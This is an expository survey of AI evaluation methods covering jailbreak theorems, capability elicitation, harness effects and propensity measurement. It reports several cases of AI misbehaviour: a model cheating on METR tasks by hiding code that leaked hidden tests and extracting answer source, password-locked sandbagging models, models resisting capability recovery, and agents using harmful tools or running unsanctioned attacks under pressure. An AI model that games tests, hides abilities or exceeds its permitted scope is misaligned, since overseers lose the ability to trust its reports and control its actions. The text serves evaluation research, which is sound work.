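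An attack success rate is a poor summary of such a system because, if the checking program is correct, the rate for forbidden actions is zero by construction. An evaluator learns more by measuring the share of useful tasks that the policies allow and by looking for harm that they permit. Engineers have to turn "no harmful actions" into exact rules, and an attacker may do harm while obeying all of them, a general difficulty that Böhme calls operationalization. In the example, a dishonest colleague with access to the document could have the assistant send it without breaking the policy.

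### Theorems about what no defence can do

Engineers can prove things about a particular program, especially one they wrote with the proof in mind, like seL4, despite mathematical results that seem to rule out guarantees altogether. One such result is Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Böhme lists the theorem among the fundamental limits on security analysis and adds that such limits have never stopped progress in practice.

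A theorem that Wolf and colleagues published in 2023, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applies more directly to chat assistants. They score behaviour from −1 (bad) to +1 (good) and treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources,

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+,$$

where *P*<sub>−</sub> behaves badly, *P*<sub>+</sub> makes up the rest, and α is the weight of the bad part. They assume that

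- α is greater than zero, however small
- text from the bad part remains distinguishable from the rest, so that each sentence of it carries on average at least a fixed amount of evidence, β, about which part produced it
- the bad part's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes first.

Under these assumptions, some prompt will bring the model's average score as close to γ as one likes. The prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α and in proportion to 1/β.

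In the proof, the prompt consists of text that the bad part would be likely to produce, and each sentence raises the odds that the text comes from the bad part. Suppose α, the bad part's initial share of the mixture, is one in a million and each sentence multiplies the odds by 7.4. After seven sentences the odds are slightly better than even, and after ten the bad part accounts for 99.8% of the mixture. Training that reduces α to one in a trillion would only double the number of sentences needed to reach even odds. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which weakens a behaviour without removing it is not safe against hostile prompts. They also suggest that training on human feedback may make the two parts easier to tell apart, which would shorten the prompt needed.

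The third assumption, that the bad part stays bad after any prompt, is the easiest to dispute. A developer can train a model to recover, for instance by refusing after a conversation has started badly. Whether real models trained this way still contain a part that meets the condition is an empirical question. The theorem also shows only that a prompt exists. Finding one could in principle take a lot of computation, but people have found jailbreaks easily enough that this offers limited reassurance. A limit on prompt length could also block the attack, but the required length grows so slowly that the limit might have to be too short for ordinary use.

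Wolf and several of the same colleagues showed in 2024 that a different kind of intervention, changing the model's internal representations while it runs, can give a guarantee in a related mathematical framework. Good behaviour increases in proportion to the size of the change, while the loss of helpfulness grows with its square, so a small change can be worth making even though a large one may ruin the model.

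The theorem also applies only to the language model. In CaMeL, a hostile prompt may well take over the model that reads the meeting notes, as the theorem predicts, but that model has no tools, and the program that checks each action isn't part of the mixture.

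## Capability scores when performance can be drawn out or faked in new ways

CaMeL and similar designs limit what a program will let a language model do. Developers often want to make a different claim, that the model itself can't do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. They usually support this claim with a low score on a capability test. But the score may be low only because the evaluators chose a poor prompt, allowed too few tries or left out a tool the model needed. Finding conditions that bring out what a model can do is called elicitation, and people keep finding new ways to do it.

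This is why, as Grey and Segerie observed, evaluators can prove that a system has an ability by drawing it out but can't prove that it lacks one. To prove a lack, they would have to rule out every prompt, tool and training method, including those not yet invented. A capability score is therefore a lower bound, like the result of training an opponent against a Go program.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

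Even the claim that a system has an ability takes more than one success to support. A program that outputs random words will occasionally answer any question correctly, so evaluators normally look for reliable success. For a dangerous ability, though, one success may be enough to cause concern.

Reliable success can also be misleading. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, scored well on a test of logical inference largely by following three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did much worse when the researchers wrote examples for which the rules gave the wrong answer. A model may also have seen the test questions and answers during training.

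*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* cites an account of capability that tries to deal with such cases. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt an old idea from philosophy, that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. In their version, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across test questions whenever that output is best explained as directed at X.

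They use "trying" as shorthand for the part about explanation and don't assume that a model has intentions. For language models, they propose testing whether the output changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to X, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. If the prompt began "Whatever I ask, output 57", the model would still answer 57 after 23 was replaced with 24, so its original correct answer would have been a coincidence.

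To apply the definition, an evaluator generates many questions, asks them under several sets of conditions, throws out the answers that don't count as attempts and checks how often the rest succeed. If the success rate is high under any one set of conditions, the model has the ability.

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which turns a list of tokens into scores for the next one. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the method of splitting text into tokens, the sampling settings and any content filter. They admit that this boundary is largely conventional. As a rule of thumb, they count a feature as part of the model if evaluators hold it fixed in every test, and they accept that a sufficiently elaborate program around a model creates a new model.

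The distinction between trying and succeeding helps explain what safety training does. Training the invoice assistant to refuse forgeries makes it try less often, but it may forge invoices just as well when a jailbreak gets it to try. Harding and Sharadin think most training on human feedback works this way, partly because a little further training undoes it. They regard a model that has had such further training (fine-tuning) as a different model. Still, if fine-tuning needs very little computing power to produce an ability, they take this as indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

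Harding and Sharadin discuss several difficulties with their account. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the second half of their test can't be applied. Behaviour alone also can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs. A harder case is a model trained so well that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that it had lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the model have some reasonable chance of producing an output that counts as an attempt.

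Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimate capability from success on increasingly demanding tasks. Their estimates also depend on elicitation, because a poor prompt can lower success at every level of difficulty and make the estimate too low.

### Improving a hacking agent for less than $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker with a small budget could raise an agent's score. The researchers started with an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, inside an existing agent program. They tested it on exercises in which the agent has to find hidden text called a flag. The main results come from 36 tasks in InterCode CTF, which is drawn from a competition for high school students.

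The imagined attacker gets no outside help, so any improvement has to come from the model itself and from seeing which attempts find the flag. Wei and colleagues varied five things.

| What the attacker changes | What happened |
|---|---|
| Number of tries per task | Success rose, with diminishing returns |
| Number of steps per try | Success rose, but the agent often got stuck repeating a command |
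| The prompt, which the model rewrites after each failure | Success rose faster than with plain repetition |
| The model, retrained on 33 of its own successful runs | It did better on new tasks, but too much retraining made its attempts less varied |
| The agent's workflow, redesigned by the same model | The search found better workflows, though results varied widely along the way |

For repeated tries they used a standard measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. If an evaluator runs a task *n* times and sees *c* successes, the estimate is

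$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 3 successes in 12 runs, the estimate is 25% for one try and 84% for five.

The unmodified agent solved 58% of the tasks on one try. With 8 hours on a single H100 graphics processor, which cost less than $36, the best method raised the success rate to above 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%. The largest gains came from methods that allow many tries, so part of the improvement comes from the extra tries. The team also picked the best settings using the same 36 tasks, and luck may have contributed a little. Rewriting the prompt still beat plain repetition with the same number of tries, and neither extra tries nor luck fully accounts for that advantage.

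An attacker can't always retry. If a website locks an account after several failed logins, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand on practice tasks, which takes more computing power. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing situations where the attacker can retry separately from those where they can't.

Wei and colleagues also compare the number of tries per task in earlier evaluations. OpenAI's report on its o3 and o4-mini models used 12, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 30, and the British and American government institutes used 10 for OpenAI's o1. Wei and colleagues ask evaluators to keep raising the number of tries and steps until the score stops improving, and to show that it has. This would establish that more tries and steps won't raise the score, but a new tool or a better workflow still might. Real attackers could add web browsing or rewrite prompts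 by hand after studying the failures, and the study allowed neither.

### One model under two harnesses

A harness is the program that passes a model its input, carries out its actions and controls what it sees of its own past. Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed that changing the harness can affect a model's score more than changing the amount of reasoning. The tests used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. People can solve all of the games, and the score reflects how few moves a model needs compared with people.

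ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for its own models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
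| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. They come from different reasoning levels, but the gap is still 36 points when both use the "max" level. At that level, the higher score also cost less, about $17,300 compared with $26,100. In the Standard harness, a little reasoning gave a worse score than none, so an evaluator can't assume that more reasoning always draws out better performance.

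OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the leaderboard that the model couldn't play that game. OpenAI made these measurements itself and benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra make the explanation credible.

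Many reports soon made a false comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Harding and Sharadin would favour giving each model the conditions in which it does best, since identical conditions may hold one model back more than another. That approach suits a claim about what GPT-6 Astra can do, and the relevant figure for such a claim is 99.9%. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it wants to compare companies' models through the same simple interface and thinks a truly general system should be able to use such an interface. It now publishes both scores with labels. It also tried a third harness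 that let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, and it attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

### Goodhart's law

Weak elicitation makes a capability score too low. People and systems can also make it too high by improving the score without improving the ability. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

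The reason is that a score depends partly on the thing it is meant to measure and partly on other things. Suppose a coding model honestly solves a share *c* of tasks, and on a share *e* of the others it finds some trick that fools the automatic tests. Its measured score is

$$c+(1-c)\,e.$$

If *c* is 40% and the model knows no tricks, the score is 40% and measures what it should. If the model learns tricks that work on half the remaining tasks, the score rises to 70% with no improvement in coding. Training a model to raise the score rewards both better coding and more tricks, and the tricks are often easier to learn.

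In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished several versions of Goodhart's law, including an adversarial one, in which someone with a different goal knows what the metric rewards and acts to score well while pursuing that goal. Ordinary over-optimisation exploits flaws that training happens to find, but an adversary looks for them and can find new ones after the evaluator fixes the old ones.

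### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, tricks of this kind made one of the best-known capability measures almost unusable. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol to find its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives a model many software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve of success against length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. For a strong model, the result depends heavily on a few long tasks.

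METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task, it concealed code in its intermediate submissions, and that code revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

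| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule, which doesn't count cheating as success. If cheating did count, the model's time horizon would be nearly seven working weeks, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

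How cheating is counted can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model honestly solves 30 of 100 tasks, cheats on 40 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (30 out of 60) if the 40 tasks are left out. Without cheating, the model might have solved anywhere from none to all of those 40 tasks, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

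METR did have a rule in advance. It fixed which figure follows from the standard method, so nobody could choose the most convenient of the three after seeing them. But it couldn't show what the model would have done on the tasks where it cheated. Counting those runs as failures makes sense if the claim is about how often the model completes a task as instructed. If the claim is about what the model can do, Harding and Sharadin's method would leave those runs out, because a model that steals the answer isn't attempting the task. Harding and Sharadin also warn against drawing conclusions when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. METR ran into this problem, since leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

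The usual rule also does not guarantee that 11.3 hours is too low, because any cheating that METR failed to notice counted as success. METR's definition of cheating is broad enough to cover new tricks, but someone has to recognise them. A fixed list of banned tricks would be easier to apply but also easier to get around.

A more detailed rule could, for example, have required the evaluators to close each loophole, run the task again, and declare the measurement invalid if the three ways of scoring still differed by more than a factor of two. That might have produced a usable number, especially since METR thinks the wording of tasks affects how often models cheat. No scoring rule could have recovered the missing information without new runs.

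METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Goodhart's law also applies to the rate of detected cheating, because training a model until that rate is low may produce an honest model or one that hides its cheating better.

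### Hidden abilities

A system can also defeat a capability test by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would matter most for tests of dangerous abilities, because companies use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Researchers can't use ordinary models to check a method for finding hidden abilities, because nobody knows which hidden abilities those models have. Instead, they train models to do badly unless the input contains a password, so that the hidden ability is known in advance.

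Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used such models in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and the other had to say which ones. The second team first had 160 hours in which it could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how strongly the second team believed each model was sandbagging.

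| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The team's percentages probably overstate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% on each sandbagger and at most 50% on each harmless model. Even so, the team wrote after the first phase that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

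Cedar was hard to catch because its makers had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, it answered 8, with muddled working like the weaker model's. Given the password, it gave the correct answer, 11. An answer like the first would probably pass Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, and so count as an honest failure, because it would change if the list changed and stay the same if the question were reworded. Their definition still correctly counts Cedar as capable, because it succeeds under some conditions, but an evaluator who doesn't know the password may never find them.

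Harmless models often looked like sandbaggers. Yew's makers had added layers that do nothing to a small model so that it appeared larger, and the testers became suspicious when it did worse than they expected for a model of that size. A program that searched transcripts for signs of sandbagging flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test, on the grounds that a model might aim for 50% to avoid attention. Prompting didn't distinguish the two groups either, because seemingly irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of sandbaggers. Measurements of internal activity did point to Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to use them as evidence.

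Fine-tuning worked much better. The team took a stronger model's correct worked answer to one test question and trained a model on it repeatedly. After this training, Cedar scored higher than it did with its password. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking tasks during the contest, but when they tried it afterward, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the size of an improvement is a poor guide to how much a model was hiding.

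Some harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test. Nearly every model learned to play perfect noughts and crosses, because the opponent always made the same moves and the model could copy the demonstration. Improvement after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. But an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to decide whether it was sandbagging. If one example raises the score by 10 points and the model hasn't just copied the answer, the original score was too low.

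The method needs an example from the same kind of task. Training on other tasks exposed Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but would have missed a model that hid one narrow ability. Training the models not to refuse achieved nothing. For a task beyond any existing system, someone would have to write the correct answer by hand. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a password may be easier to overcome than a model's own strategy for hiding an ability, and that ten models (including five from a practice round) and one team of testers are too few to estimate a detection rate.

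According to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on correct examples, can already draw out hidden abilities when evaluators have the model's weights. Reinforcement learning may be less dependable because it strengthens a model's own successful attempts, so it can't work if the model never makes any. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), researchers trained models to underperform deliberately, and those models resisted attempts to restore their abilities by reinforcement learning.

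### What a capability score supports

A capability score is a lower bound on what a system can do only if the successes are real. Memorised answers and undetected cheating can push the score above the system's true level, and so can luck if evaluators report only the best of many settings. Evaluators can avoid this inflation from luck by choosing the settings on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another. The inflation must be small for GPT-6 Astra, since its six scores in the Provider Adapter were all between 96.7% and 99.9%.

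The bound also needs a date, because a score can become outdated without any change to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games almost tripled when OpenAI changed only the harness. A useful report therefore gives the date, the exact model and harness, the number of tries, and the computing power and expert time evaluators spent on elicitation. It also states whether they fine-tuned the model and on how many examples.

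A low score is evidence that a particular search failed, for instance that 200 hours of expert work and fine-tuning on 16 examples did not produce a working attack. The result is more useful if the evaluators tried harder than a likely attacker would. One try with a standard prompt isn't enough when $36 of computing can improve the result by 40%.

A claim that a model can't do something is easier to defend when the developer controls how the model is used. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a model's general ability from its ability in a particular deployment. If a company lets customers choose only from a fixed menu of questions, evaluators can test the whole menu, even though the model could do much more. Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can change the harness or fine-tune the model, so evaluators should do both before reporting that the model lacks an ability.

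## How propensities are measured

Two coding agents may be equally able to delete a company's backups, but one never does it and the other does it whenever a deadline is close. Evaluators can't detect this difference with a capability test, so they have to measure the agents' propensity to delete the backups. Researchers measure propensities by counting how often a system misbehaves across written scenarios, estimating its position on a scale for some trait, or mapping how the chance of the behaviour changes with the situation. Each method relies on a different assumption about untested contexts, which an opponent will look for.

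### Rates over written scenarios

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) aims to separate what a model would do from what it can do. It gives a language model a simulated job and two tools that could each finish it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions say that both tools achieve the same result, warn against the harmful one and describe the damage it would do. Because the tools are simulated, a model needs no skill in hacking or chemistry to choose the harmful one.

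The safe tool never works. Every call to it returns an error that blames the software behind the tool, so the model can keep trying, give up or switch to the harmful tool. Meanwhile it receives a series of 12 increasingly insistent messages, whose senders range from an automated system to a top executive. A series applies one of six kinds of pressure:

- an urgent deadline
- financial loss for the company
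- loss of computing power or data
- an offer of more authority
- a threat to shut down or replace the agent
- signs that nobody is watching closely.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and "self-proliferation", in which an AI system copies itself or escapes human control. Running each scenario with all six pressures makes 5,874 tasks. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the harmful tool.

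*Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) measured how often 12 models used a harmful tool with and without pressure. On average, they used it in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% under maximum pressure. OpenAI's o3 did best, with rates of 2.2% and 10.5%.

The researchers also renamed the harmful tool. In one scenario, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode", while the tool's function and the warning about its consequences stayed the same.

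| Model, under maximum pressure | Harmful name | Neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 59.3% |

Sehwag and colleagues call this shallow alignment, because the models seem to react to alarming words more than to consequences. For o3, pressure added about 8 percentage points, and the neutral name added another 30.

The score also depends on how the benchmark weights its contexts. If half the tools had harmful names and half had neutral ones, o3 would score about 25% under pressure. Engineers rarely name a tool after the harm it could do, so the 40.3% with neutral names may be closer to what a company would see. The mix of subjects matters too. Scale AI's *PropensityBench*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, reports higher scores for hacking and self-proliferation than for biology and chemistry, so a benchmark with more hacking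 scenarios would make the same models look worse.

Sehwag and Siegel conclude that models chose the harmful option in nearly half of all high-stakes scenarios. This is true in their benchmark, where the safe tool always fails, but not necessarily in high-stakes work in general. If one job in a thousand resembled these scenarios and the average model behaved well in the rest, it would misuse a tool in about one job in 2,000.

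Some of the rise under pressure may also come from repetition, just as repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. A model with a constant 5% chance of giving in after each of the 12 messages would give in in 46% of scenarios, even if the later messages were no more persuasive than the first. To isolate the effect of pressure, an evaluator would have to compare these messages with 12 neutral reminders.

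Rates from different scenarios can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) switched off, completed unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). OpenAI had separately tested whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in browsing and office work.

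All these results may be correct, because the scenarios differed. A company choosing between the two models needs to know which scenarios are most like its own work, and it can't learn that from the percentages.

### A position on a trait scale

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that a rate depends on the mix of situations and can confuse propensity with ability when some situations are harder than others. Their alternative, published in February 2026, adapts item response theory, which psychologists use to place test takers and questions on a common scale. In its usual form, the chance that someone with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* is

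$$P=\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *a* sets its steepness. More ability always helps, but more of a propensity may not, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each question a lower limit *b<sub>l</sub>* and an upper limit *b<sub>u</sub>*. The system is likely to succeed only if its propensity level lies between them.

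One example question offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so a system that maximises its expected winnings takes the middle option. A reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500, and one that is slightly too cautious takes the certain $10. On a scale from −3 (very risk-seeking) to 3 (very risk-averse), the researchers set this question's limits at −3 and 1.

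To turn the band into a probability, they multiply a curve that rises at the lower limit by one that falls at the upper limit:

$$P=\frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2},\qquad r=\frac{b_u-b_l}{2},\qquad a'=a+e^{1/r}-1.$$

Here *r* is half the band's width. Dividing by σ(*a′r*)<sup>2</sup> makes the chance exactly 1 at the middle of the band, however narrow the band is. Replacing *a* with *a′* makes the sides of narrow bands steeper, which keeps the chance close to one half at each limit.

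For the gamble, with *a* = 1, *r* is 2 and *a′* is about 1.65, so the denominator is about 0.93. At trait level 1, the rising curve is almost 1 and the falling curve is 0.5, which gives 0.5/0.93, or about 0.54. The same calculation at other levels gives:

| Trait level | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.54 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary one for capability, so the same framework can describe both propensity and capability.

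The width of the band reflects how biased a system can be and still answer a question correctly. Suppose a system that prefers red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to cause a mistake, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will. If colour plays no part in the question, the band covers the whole scale.

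An evaluator assigns the bands first, then gives the system many questions and finds the value of θ that makes the system's results most likely. A system that succeeds on questions with an upper limit of 2 and fails on those with an upper limit of 0 probably has a trait level between 0 and 2. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assign the bands from written rubrics. GPT-4.1 saw only the questions, so the bands don't depend on which systems passed.

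The study measured four traits: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). Each trait had about 250 questions, which were easy so that models would rarely answer wrongly for lack of ability. The 12 models were GPT-4o, o1 and ten from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each model answered the questions without a system prompt and with seven prompts that asked for trait levels from −3 to 3.

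Some models had strong tendencies without any prompt. Llama 3.2, for example, had a risk aversion of −2.79, close to the reckless end of the scale. Prompts usually moved the traits in the intended direction. The correlation between requested and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and trait, but for introversion it was that high in only four of the 12 models. A trait level therefore describes a model together with its system prompt.

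The estimate can also fail. When o1 was prompted to be extremely prudent, its estimated level was −13.68 ± 393 on a scale meant to run from −3 to 3. Its answers did not provide enough information to place it on the scale.

### Predictions on new tasks

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right, using labels for 18 kinds of capability that the questions demanded. They checked whether adding labels for the traits improved the predictions. They scored the classifier by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

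In one experiment, the supplied text answered only half of the 360 questions, so a model that claims to know too much should do badly. With a neutral system prompt, adding labels for all four traits raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.693.

The other used six existing tests that nobody had designed around these traits, including the LSAT and the SAT, and dropped the artificial colour trait. When the classifier had trained on other questions from the same tests, the trait labels added only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When it predicted results on a test it had never seen, they added 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of 12 models.

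The labels helped more on unfamiliar tests, which is encouraging, but the gain is small. The classifier also worked from labels on the questions, so the experiment shows that the labels contain useful information. It tests less directly whether a trait level estimated from 250 synthetic questions predicts behaviour elsewhere.

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the method from four traits to 28, including altruism, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism and ten basic human values. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions set in contexts such as financial advice and cybersecurity, each with an intended band. GPT-5.1 then assigned a band to each question without seeing the intended one. Both limits of its band matched the intended limits exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level for 83.2%.

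Moving the upper limit of the gamble by one level, from 1 to 2, would raise the predicted chance of success at trait level 1 from 0.54 to 0.85. Agreement was worst for bands that stop at zero, where fewer than one in ten matched exactly. Romero and colleagues point out that they have no independent truth to compare the bands with, since they used the same rubrics to write the questions and to rate them. They haven't yet used the battery to measure any AI system and leave agents to future work.

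### The response curve

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that most scores for AI systems don't measure capabilities or propensities. It compares benchmarking to taking the temperature of tea with eight makeshift indicators, such as a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and some tubes of unknown liquid. If five of the eight respond, the tea scores 62.5%. Hotter tea tends to score higher, but the score depends on which indicators were available, and nobody can use it to predict what would happen at an untested temperature.

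They regard capabilities and propensities as dispositions, and would measure them as engineers measure the fragility of a glass, by finding how much force breaks it. For an AI system, this means plotting how the probability of a behaviour, *p(v|c)*, changes with measurable features of the context. These features are demands for a capability, such as the number of steps in a calculation, and incentives for a propensity, such as a user's apparent need or signs of oversight.

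Voudouris and colleagues set out four steps for measuring either one.

1. Define the subject. A fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, but someone who drops the box is testing the glass and the box together. A filter around a language model is like the box.
2. Hypothesise which features of the context cause the behaviour.
3. Put those features on a scale before testing the system. If evaluators call a task difficult because the system failed it, they can't then use the difficulty to explain the failure.
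4. Vary the features, repeat each test enough times to allow for randomness, and map how the probability of the behaviour responds.

Early hypotheses may be wrong. Voudouris and colleagues note that the first thermometer makers had mistaken theories of heat and still made progress, because they stated their assumptions and could correct them.

The paper offers only toy examples, not data. Its example of a propensity shows how easily an evaluation can measure the wrong thing. The paper first describes the propensity as a tendency to give honest answers, but the behaviour it proposes to record is giving disallowed advice, which a perfectly honest system might do.

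Suppose an evaluator of the invoice assistant rates how urgent each user's request sounds, from 0 to 3, and varies whether the assistant is told that staff will review the conversation. The table shows the hypothetical chance that the assistant forges the invoice in each case.

| Urgency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review | 0.7% | 2.9% | 12% | 38% |
| No review | 1.8% | 7.6% | 27% | 62% |

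The average of the eight cells is 19%, the score a scenario benchmark with equal weights would give. With the whole table, a company can apply its own weights, so the evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which company will use the assistant. If staff review every conversation, and 90% of requests are at urgency level 0 and the rest at level 1, the assistant will comply about 0.9% of the time. If staff review no conversations and the requests are split between levels 2 and 3, it will comply about 45% of the time.

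PropensityBench already has some of these elements. It applies six pressures, chosen as likely causes of misuse, at several levels, and finds that misuse rises with pressure at different rates in different models. A buyer would learn more from each model's curve of misuse against pressure, published separately for each tool name, than from the leaderboard's single figure. The levels only give an order, though. A level 8 message is meant to be more forceful than a level 4 message, but nobody has shown that it is twice as forceful, or that a deadline at level 8 is comparable to a financial threat at level 8.

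### Red teaming as measurement

Voudouris and colleagues also reject red teaming as a way to measure propensities. Red-teamers choose a small set of contexts where they expect trouble. When they elicit misbehavior, they therefore can't tell whether the system misbehaves only under contrived provocation or also in many ordinary situations. The result also depends on the people involved. In an uplift study, which tests how much an AI system helps people do something dangerous, the outcome may depend more on the team's skill, size and motivation than on the system.

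The criticism is right about propensities. If a red team spends 200 hours getting an assistant to forge an invoice, its success doesn't show how often the assistant would forge one for an impatient customer.

Defenders of red teaming can reply that they are often making a claim about the worst case rather than about propensity. A bank that expects criminals to attack its assistant needs to know whether any attack they can afford will work. The criminals will use the same kind of contrived provocation that red teamers do. Voudouris and colleagues accept that red teaming can reveal possible failures and provide evidence of danger, so the dispute is mainly about whether to call the result a measurement of propensity.

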